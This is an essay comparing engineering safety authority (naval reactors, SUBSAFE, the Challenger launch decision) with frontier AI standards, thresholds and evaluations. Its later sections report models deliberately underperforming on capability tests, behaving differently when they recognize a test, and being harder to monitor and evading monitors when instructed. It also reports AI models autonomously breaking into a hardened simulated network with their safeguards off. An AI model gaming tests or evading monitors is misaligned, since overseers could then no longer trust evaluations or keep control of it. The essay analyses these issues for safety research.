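The Navy's nuclear program began with very little to codify. In 1946, according to an account published by the Naval Submarine League, the only reactors were three built in wartime to make material for weapons and five small research reactors. Knowledge of how to get usable power from a reactor was scattered through classified files. That June the Navy sent a group of officers and civilians, including Hyman Rickover, to the laboratory at Oak Ridge to learn the subject. Rickover would run the Naval Reactors program for more than three decades. His first submarine reactor, a prototype on land called Mark I, started up in the spring of 1953.

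Rickover had to choose a metal for the inside of the reactor. According to CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, zirconium offered the best mix of properties. It conducts heat well and absorbs few of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. But natural zirconium contains hafnium, which does absorb neutrons, and scientists had separated the two metals only in experiments. Rickover chose zirconium before anyone could make it pure in quantity, so he could not have based the choice on an existing standard for reactor-grade zirconium.

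The rules came as the work went on. A history of the metal by Rickover, Geiger and Lustman describes a "preliminary phase" of supply before the first firm requirements. Rickover's foreword lists government reference books on the metallurgy of hafnium (1960) and on neutron absorbers (1962), both published at least seven years after Mark I started up. In *Ships Underseas*, an alumni magazine review of an official history of the program, the historian Louis Morton credits Rickover's organization with having "laid the basis of a new technology" by the end of 1962.

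Somebody must hold the power to set requirements before the first requirement exists. The power to refuse waivers, however, depends on there already being requirements to waive.

Early Naval Reactors is a weaker example of independence because Rickover's organization was responsible for designing and building the reactors as well as for their safety. Rickover was not an outside engineer refusing a project manager's request. His case shows that authority can exist before codified standards, but not that someone outside the project could have held it.

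### Depth limits after Thresher

SUBSAFE is a closer match. The Navy started the program two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, to work out which certification requirements had to change. While it was still working that out, the Navy limited how deep each submarine could go and how it could maneuver until someone independent had recertified that boat.

The engineer in the gas tank example could do the same after a tank of the same design burst unexpectedly. She might limit every other tank to 150 bar until someone had inspected its welds. She would not yet know which weld standard to write, or even whether the welds were at fault, but she would know that lower pressure puts less strain on a tank, and the manager could not seriously dispute that. Water pressure increases just as reliably with depth, so a shallower limit was certain to reduce the load on a submarine's hull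 and pipes.

The depth limits also rightly put the burden of proof on showing that a boat was safe. A commander could not return to full depth until his boat was recertified, and the limit applied without anyone having to prove that his particular boat was dangerous.

An arrangement like this still needs standards eventually. The Navy could impose a depth limit without new certification requirements, but it could not sensibly lift the limit without deciding what requirements a submarine had to meet. If nobody writes those requirements, an interim limit becomes permanent or lasts until a senior official loses patience and lifts it.

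The effect of the interim limits themselves is hard to judge. The Navy lost another nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion, in 1968, and the cause is still disputed.

### The Aerospace Corporation's letters

Engineers can also gain influence by doing their own analysis. The Aerospace Corporation, which the government set up in 1960, sends the Air Force a formal letter before a launch stating that it has independently verified the rocket's readiness. Its engineers start work while the design requirements are still taking shape, then review the design, the fit between rocket and payload, the hardware and software, and the launch preparations. After the flight, they study the results and pass their findings on to later missions. The corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories when the Columbia board examined it in 2003, and in the board's view it faced no schedule or cost pressure.

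NASA's own safety review before each Shuttle launch drew on little independent analysis. The corporation's engineers could routinely work out the answer themselves.

The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the Air Force's expendable rockets, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, and credited the Aerospace Corporation's involvement for the difference. Independent verification probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap it explains. The board did not say how many launches or which rockets each figure covered. New rockets tend to fail more often than established ones, so a commercial fleet with more new designs would look worse even if its checks were just as good. The Air Force may also have paid for more testing or picked more careful builders. The figures came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, so it had an interest in them.

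In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation suggested something similar for the Shuttle. An independent safety group would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, and could stop any launch by withholding it. The Columbia board did not think this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent group should be able to shut down flight preparations. Such a group could withhold its key without pointing to a broken rule, but it would still have to explain its decision to angry colleagues, and for that it would need staff and laboratories like those of the Aerospace Corporation.

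### What the Navy could already measure

A defender of the premise can reasonably reply to the Navy's cases that even if Rickover lacked a handbook, he had science to rely on. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had run a controlled chain reaction in 1942, and the wartime reactors had worked. Metallurgists could measure how well a zirconium sample conducted heat and how much hafnium was left in it. Engineers could test a pump or valve on its own before putting it near a reactor. If a contractor and Rickover's staff disagreed about a batch of metal, they could send a piece to the laboratory, and both would have to accept the result.

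The same is true of SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation. Submarine engineers knew how depth affects a hull and could inspect a pipe joint. Rocket engineers had decades of launches to learn from and could fire an engine on a test stand. On this view, authority rested on measurements that both sides trusted, rather than on the written standards themselves.

This reply is largely right, but it changes the premise. The original premise was that engineers need codified standards, which the Navy's early record contradicts. The new one is that they need an accepted way to find out who is right. That is easier to defend, and none of the Navy's cases contradicts it.

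Accepted tests are not sufficient either. Investigators measured the strength of Columbia's wing panels within months of the accident. But during the flight, engineers who thought the foam might have done serious damage could not even get a photograph of the wing. They needed someone with the power to order the test, or to hold the program to its own specification until the results came in.

The premise is therefore partly right. Written standards make authority easier to use, especially for an engineer of ordinary rank, who can cite a requirement where Rickover could rely on his position and his own staff. But they do not create authority, and people can hold it while still writing the standards. A test that both sides accept is harder to do without. The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation had such tests, so we cannot tell from their records whether an engineer's refusal would hold when her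 colleagues dispute the test itself.

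## What frontier AI has in place of standards and design margins

Frontier AI has no known margins, as the second premise of the argument about AI claims, but the premise is only partly right that the field has no written standards. Developers work under a growing number of written rules, some with the force of law. Nearly all of these rules describe how a company should organize its work, and hardly any set a limit that a model could fail to meet, like the 200-bar limit for the gas tank.

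### From an autopilot to a general-purpose model

Aircraft engineers do a lot of work before they can write down a limit. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reduces this work to eight steps. Bloomfield and Rushby specialize in showing that critical systems are safe, and both were already writing about AI in the 1980s. The table follows their account, using an autopilot as the example, and adds what goes wrong when the product is a general-purpose model.

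| Step | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The airplane, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail | The developer does not know where customers will use it |
| 2. Say what the system must do | Hold altitude within a stated range | It has no single job |
| 3. Analyze the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | The hazards depend on the use |
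| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Nobody can set a failure rate for an unidentified hazard |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | Engineers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they find nothing new | There is no complete list to check against |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | A design that other engineers can read | Training produces the behavior, and no one writes it down |
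| 7. Verify that the product meets the requirements | Code reviews, automated analysis and tests | Tests sample the behavior but do not explain it |
| 8. Argue from all this that the system is safe enough | An assurance case, which supports the decision to let it fly | The argument inherits every gap above |

The failures have two causes. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for anything that uses machine learning, because engineers do not know in detail how a trained model arrives at a particular answer. Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer does not know what the model will be used for. A company that trained a model only to hold an airplane's altitude could carry out the first five steps in the usual way, but it would still have trouble with steps 6 and 7.

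Aviation regulators avoid the problem of unknown uses by judging software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, not software on its own. Software makers still follow good general practice, just as a metal supplier checks its metal, but good metal does not prove that a wing will hold. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion of AI assurance is about the general quality of the AI, which is like the quality of the metal.

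They also observe that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, although the industry's methods there are quite elementary. They trace all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes together with mistakes in steps 1 to 4. Presumably they mean failures of the aircraft's own systems, not crashes caused by bad weather or pilot error. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and the people who set the requirements had not planned for that one sensor failing.

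Much research on AI safety tries to explain what happens inside a model, which would help with steps 6 and 7. If aviation is any guide, a developer could succeed at this and still release a dangerous product because it overlooked a hazard. Aircraft makers have a clean record at step 7 because they know how to do it and spend heavily on it, so their record does not show that verification is the easy part for AI. AI developers rely on random testing and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods give very low confidence.

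One of Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies is a guard, a separate protection system that acts if a few measurements leave a safe region. It does not require anyone to understand the model, just as the operators of a nuclear plant watch measurements such as pressure, temperature and flow rather than every event in the core. Developers mostly tried to make a model safer by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse." In 2024 they found no mention of guards in any company or government framework they examined.

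That criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, includes "classifier guards", which are separate AI models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. But these guards also learned their behavior from data, so the difficulty at step 7 also applies to them. A pressure valve is a better guard because engineers know exactly why it opens.

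### Fifty kilonewtons and ten percentage points

Suppose an aircraft bracket will never carry more than 100 kilonewtons (kN) in service, about the weight of ten tonnes. Engineers call this the limit load. Aircraft structures usually have a safety factor of 1.5, so the bracket must hold 150 kN without breaking. The firm pulls on one in a test rig. If it holds at 150 kN, there is a margin of at least 50 kN between the limit load and the load that would break it.

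Suppose an AI developer decides that a model is dangerous once it can complete 50 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, and its newest model completes 40 percent. A product manager might say that the company has a ten-point margin and can release the model.

The first problem is that a score does not measure harm. The bracket's load and strength are both measured in kilonewtons, and a load that breaks it in the rig would also break it in flight. A hacking score is a share of test tasks, whereas harm comes as stolen data, lost money or a hospital without power. Nobody has a formula that converts one into the other, so real harm might begin at a score of 70 or might already have begun at 30. Bloomfield and Rushby describe what is missing as a theory that leads "from something measured to something useful."

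The score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do. The same model might score 55 next month if users write better prompts, connect it to better tools or let it run for longer, whereas a bracket does not get weaker when someone finds a new way to pull it. A threshold that looked safe at release can therefore fail without any change to the model.

The factor of 1.5 is also partly a convention, which engineers have kept largely because aircraft that met it have rarely broken up. AI developers could likewise start with a cautious buffer and correct it with experience, which is sensible and may be better than having no buffer. But they would find it harder to correct. Aircraft engineers knew the load in each test and could examine each part that broke, whereas AI developers would have to learn from actual attacks, often without knowing which model the attacker had used or how much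 it had helped.

The buffer would also have to be wide enough for the next model. An engineer who raises the load on a bracket by 5 percent can calculate roughly how much the stress in the metal will rise. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how a new model will differ from the last, and a recent British test shows how large the surprise can be.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built to test whether a model can break in by itself. In April, a model had become the first to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's small, weakly defended network. For Zero Energy, the institute strengthened the defenses and, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains,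 did not deliberately leave a way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three separate systems of Windows accounts, one each for the corporate side, management and research. A model started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network, but it had no passwords. It had to obtain the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator. AISI told the models only this goal.

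*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. AISI and its partners had spent five months designing the test, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

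Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated software protected the computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
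- A wrongly configured router let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network had none of the neglected old equipment that real companies accumulate, and no employees for a model to trick. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

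Nobody can combine these conditions into an estimate of how far either Astra model is from breaking into a real bank. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. If the older model faced the same network with the same faults, the faults cannot explain why it always failed and the newer models always succeeded. A safety team that had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy would have had no warning from them that its successor would succeed every time.

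Simple arithmetic suggests how such a jump can happen. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose a model must complete all of them and gets one try at each. If it succeeds 85 percent of the time at each step, its chance of finishing the attack is 0.85 to the power of 32, or about 0.6 percent. If a better model succeeds 99 percent of the time, its chance is about 72 percent. Real models can go back and try again, so this exaggerates the effect, but the score on a whole attack can still rise much faster than the model's skill at single steps.

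The security company Irregular tested the same two generations on individual tasks and found smaller differences. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model averaged 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 85 percent. On evading detection, Astra averaged 52 percent and Sol 51. Irregular's tests differed from AISI's, so these scores do not explain the Zero Energy result, but they do show that the apparent gap between two models depends heavily on the choice of test.

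Versions of a single model can also differ. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. Each version made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference, which is another reason not to treat a few points as a margin.

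### Process standards in Europe and the United States

The written rules for AI closest to ordinary engineering standards are process standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is similar but is voluntary guidance rather than a formal standard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST wants organizations to record why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and in what settings people will use it, and to revise these answers as they learn more. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk.

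Most AI standards also predate general-purpose models, or at least were written for narrower systems. They rely on each organization knowing its role. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, distinguishes AI producers, providers, and customers. A frontier developer may be both producer and provider, and a customer who retrains the model for a new job becomes something like a producer too. When such a model causes harm, the standards give little guidance on who should have analyzed the hazard.

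Europe has the most ambitious standards program. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that meets a "harmonised standard", one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. This could give safety staff something like the tank engineer's rulebook, because a manager who ignored the standard would give up that presumption.

The program is late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses or for safety functions in products. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

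The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, so it is a process standard, like the ISO 9000 series that NASA adopted. The other standards were still in development. On November 27, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

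None of this work covers frontier models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The first standard for high-risk systems came about three years and five months after the request. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce its first standard in mid-2030.

The US federal government has neither a comparable legal scheme nor a settled technical requirement for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers, but they would still need a measure of what counts as acceptable.

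### Legal duties to write a framework and follow it

Lawmakers have not waited for the standards. They have required developers to write their own rules and keep to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this approach to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards. Few such standards contain anything specific to frontier models, so developers have wide freedom in what they write. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before the developer has to stop.

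Other industries have defined how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers can dispute whether a plant's true figure is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000, but they know what they are estimating and which of those figures would be unacceptable.

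Developers of general-purpose models may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must write a safety and security framework. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains that the framework must state who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the risks. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but following it does not bring the presumption of compliance.

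Unlike voluntary promises, these duties are enforceable. The EU began enforcing AI Act rules on August 2, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A safety researcher in California can now tell a manager that skipping a test in the company's framework would break the law, which gives the researcher more leverage than a memo the manager is free to ignore.

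However, the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it, just as a NASA project can relax a safety factor that it set for itself. A product team that finds a requirement inconvenient can ask for the next version to be different instead of seeking a waiver. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revision may be reasonable in a field that changes this fast, and California requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework.

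### Acceptance criteria

The last kind of rule, a technical acceptance criterion, would state the result that a model must achieve before release. Developers mostly have descriptions in words instead. For example, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

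The threshold is far better than nothing, and AISI thought that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it. But a reader has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened", whereas a tank engineer can read a pressure gauge without having to settle questions like these. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI saw the same model defeat a network that AISI described as hardened. Both may be right, since they used different targets and probably different meanings of the word. Before release, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

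Anthropic has a numerical threshold for deciding that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Progress must run at twice the rate the company would otherwise expect and at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. The factor of two is less firm than an engineering safety factor because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so two careful analysts could reach different answers from the same records.

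In the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, or which protections the model will then need. The policy therefore calls for developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of relying on the fixed safety levels of earlier versions. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility may lead to wide disagreement about what a good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

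This admission is good evidence for the second premise because it comes from a company that has good reason to want a usable test. It also means that Anthropic's safety staff can insist that somebody make the argument for safety, but cannot show in advance what result would settle it.

Many developers avoid setting an absolute limit by asking how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. European transport regulators use a similar rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. The rule works when everyone uses the same baseline, but AI developers have compared new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release is 5 percent riskier than the one before, every comparison will look harmless, but after ten releases the risk will have risen by 63 percent.

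### Disagreement about what to do next

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks the demand for new AI standards is largely a mistake and that regulators should apply the standards they have. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argued that safety-critical and defense systems must already meet established levels of acceptable risk, and that general-purpose models should not be exempt. In their view, AI companies have weakened these requirements by replacing the traditional methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones of their own.

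This works well when someone has chosen a use for the model. If a hospital wants a model to set drug doses, it can describe the patients, list the hazards and choose a tolerable error rate without knowing how the model works internally. If the developer can't supply evidence that the model meets that rate, the hospital can refuse to use it, and its engineer can defend that decision without a theory of machine learning.

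The approach is harder to apply to the release of a model that millions of people will use for their own purposes, because there is no hospital to carry out steps 1 to 5. A regulator who strictly enforced aviation's failure rates would have to forbid the release, since no developer could show that its model met them. Some people would welcome that result, but it would follow from the burden of proof rather than from a measured failure rate.

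Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and wrote the essay on high-reliability engineering, believes that the field lacks an understanding of the systems it builds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, holds a similar view. Its leaders argue that developers grow their models instead of designing them, and so do not understand what they have made. On this view, any acceptance criterion that a committee wrote for advanced AI today would be based on guesses.

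Khlaaf and MIRI would often both refuse a manager who asked to use a poorly understood model in a dangerous setting. Khlaaf would refuse because the model had not met the standard, and MIRI because nobody yet knew what the standard should be. They disagree about much else, including how seriously to take the danger of human extinction, but they differ most over whether more engineering discipline could soon change their answer.

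Ziosi and colleagues take a more piecemeal approach. They sort the open problems by whether the science is unsettled, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but have not done it properly. They name who should work on each problem but do not offer solutions, and they warn that a stage with few listed problems may be unexplored.

The paper's first seven problems, on defining a system's scope and objectives, are encouraging because the paper does not attribute any of them mainly to unsettled science. Four are shortcomings in implementation, such as most organizations' failure to list the ways people might misuse a model. The other three are conflicts with established practice. For example, it is hard to say where one company's responsibility ends when many firms build on the same model.

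This suggests that Byrnes and MIRI are right about steps 6 and 7, but that their point should not delay work on the earlier steps. Without a breakthrough in understanding how models work, developers could still agree on a common baseline for comparing new models, publish lists of foreseeable misuse and work through a few representative uses as an aircraft engineer would. A safety researcher would then have more written requirements to cite when she refused a release, though she would still not know how far a model that scores 40 is from causing serious harm.

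## Whether contested evidence can support a binding decision

A product manager can nearly always find a reasonable objection to an AI safety finding, so the third premise of the argument about AI is fairly accurate. But contested evidence does not rule out a binding decision. Shuttle engineers also had to decide from inconclusive data, and a reviewer who is often wrong can still be worth obeying if she prevents enough harm.

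### Measurement, harm and acceptable risk

Suppose the gauge reads 230 bar. The gas-tank engineer and her manager could disagree about the measurement, the harm, or how much risk is acceptable. He might say that the gauge is faulty. He might trust the gauge but expect a tank at that pressure to leak slowly instead of bursting. Or he might agree that the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting and think the flight is worth that risk.

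A second gauge would settle the dispute about measurement, and burst tests would settle much of the dispute about harm. But no test can show how much risk people should accept. In a mature field, someone has usually decided the acceptable level in advance, as the UK's nuclear regulator did when it set limits on the risk of death.

In frontier AI, all three questions can be open at once, so a manager who loses the argument about a score can start another about what the score implies. Even a company with a limit for each danger would still have to decide how to combine a model's risks into an overall judgment, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list both issues as unresolved.

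### Biological and cyber capability

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has examples of all three disputes. Anthropic asked outside experts to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. Refusals also made the scores harder to interpret. Several scores came from an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

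The dispute about harm is clearest in a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by DNA synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic warned that the automatic grading might reject workable designs and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

In another test, on running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are fair, but they also show that a score does little to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold when the developer can still question the test afterwards.

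Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible", and released the model. Someone could accept every measurement in the card and still think a risk above negligible is too high.

Anthropic had to act without settling these questions. A model meets one of its thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models meet this threshold, so it has "conservatively" treated them as if they do and applied the matching protections. A model meets a higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot, but restricted access to some biology research abilities anyway.

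These are binding decisions made on contested evidence, which counts against the strong conclusion that such decisions must wait until the science is settled. However, Anthropic itself chose the default, and adding safeguards was probably much less of a burden than withholding the model would have been.

Cyber capability is easier to measure because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. The two Astra models defeated the Zero Energy network, so the disagreement is over what that result implies for a real company with people defending it, and how much of that risk to accept.

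### Tests that a model recognizes

A misaligned model pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. Testing for this is harder than testing for capability because the tester wants to know what the model will do when nobody is testing it. Similarly, a driving examiner can see that a candidate is able to keep to the speed limit, but not whether he will do so after the test.

Models are fairly good at telling when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did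 best.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform.

If badly behaved models can recognize a test, a pass may be very weak evidence that a model is well behaved, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved model passes the test 95 percent of the time, while a bad model that cannot recognize it passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is bad from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If bad models usually recognize the test and pass it 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent.

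Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, similarly concluded that because the model recognized tests more often, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment," according to Transformer. OpenAI reported that Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but said in its safety overview that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies partly on the kind of test that is less informative when the model recognizes it.

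Researchers also disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

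In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A manager could reasonably say that the 43 percent proves nothing about real use, and a safety researcher could say that the model's good behavior in tests proves nothing about it either.

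Developers have so little to count that they describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely", and lists the model's awareness of being tested as one limitation of that argument. The report also discusses the company's decision to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low, after incidents during its cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The change was probably sensible, but nobody can check the difference between "very low" and "low" against a record of past catastrophes.

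Capability tests are more conclusive when the model succeeds. If a model breaks into a network, it has shown that it can, but if it fails, the test may have been inadequate. A misalignment test can leave open whether the model is misaligned, regardless of the result.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Mature engineering fields also have to make decisions with inconclusive data. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against it.

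The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The rubber seals, called O-rings, had been at an estimated 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch, in January 1985. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the seals any colder than that, because they feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly to close the joint.

According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, their evidence was mixed:

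- After the January 1985 flight, Boisjoly had seen jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.
- A flight at 75°F had also let gas past a ring, although the traces were smaller and lighter.
- In two tests at 30°F the rings had sealed, but in a test device and not in a real booster joint.
- Rings had still sealed after testers cut large pieces out of them.
- Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

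When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later testified that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed "things going in the wrong direction." The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials thought the data "didn't hold together."

The Shuttle had written limits and calculated margins, and people argued about those too. McDonald understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any cold.

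Managers at Mulloy's level also believed there was ample margin for flying with damaged rings. Vaughan describes in *NASA Cultures* how engineers arrived at such margins. They examined the first damage, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and took later flights with less damage as a sign that they had fixed the problem.

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping its recommendation. Its managers instead asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then told NASA that the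 data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove this, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they never could have, because five of the seals did not fail. An accurate forecast would have been that most of the seals would hold.

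If NASA had followed its usual rule that a launch must be shown to be safe, the same data would have kept Challenger on the ground, since nobody could show that the joint was safe at 26°F. The inconclusive evidence could support a binding decision to launch or not to launch, depending on which side had to prove its case.

Mulloy's defense deserves some weight. NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and he thought the engineers were inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. A permanent 53-degree rule might have delayed the next launch until April. But NASA could have waited for a warmer day without making the rule permanent.

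A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, argues that AI developers have repeated NASA's mistake of placing the burden of proof on people who want to wait. The claim is hard to judge because the post relies on published documents and the pace of releases, not on the record of any release meeting. Anthropic's written policy puts the burden on the developer, and its cautious treatment of known weapons fits that policy. But NASA also normally put the burden on those who wanted to fly, and that changed in a single evening.

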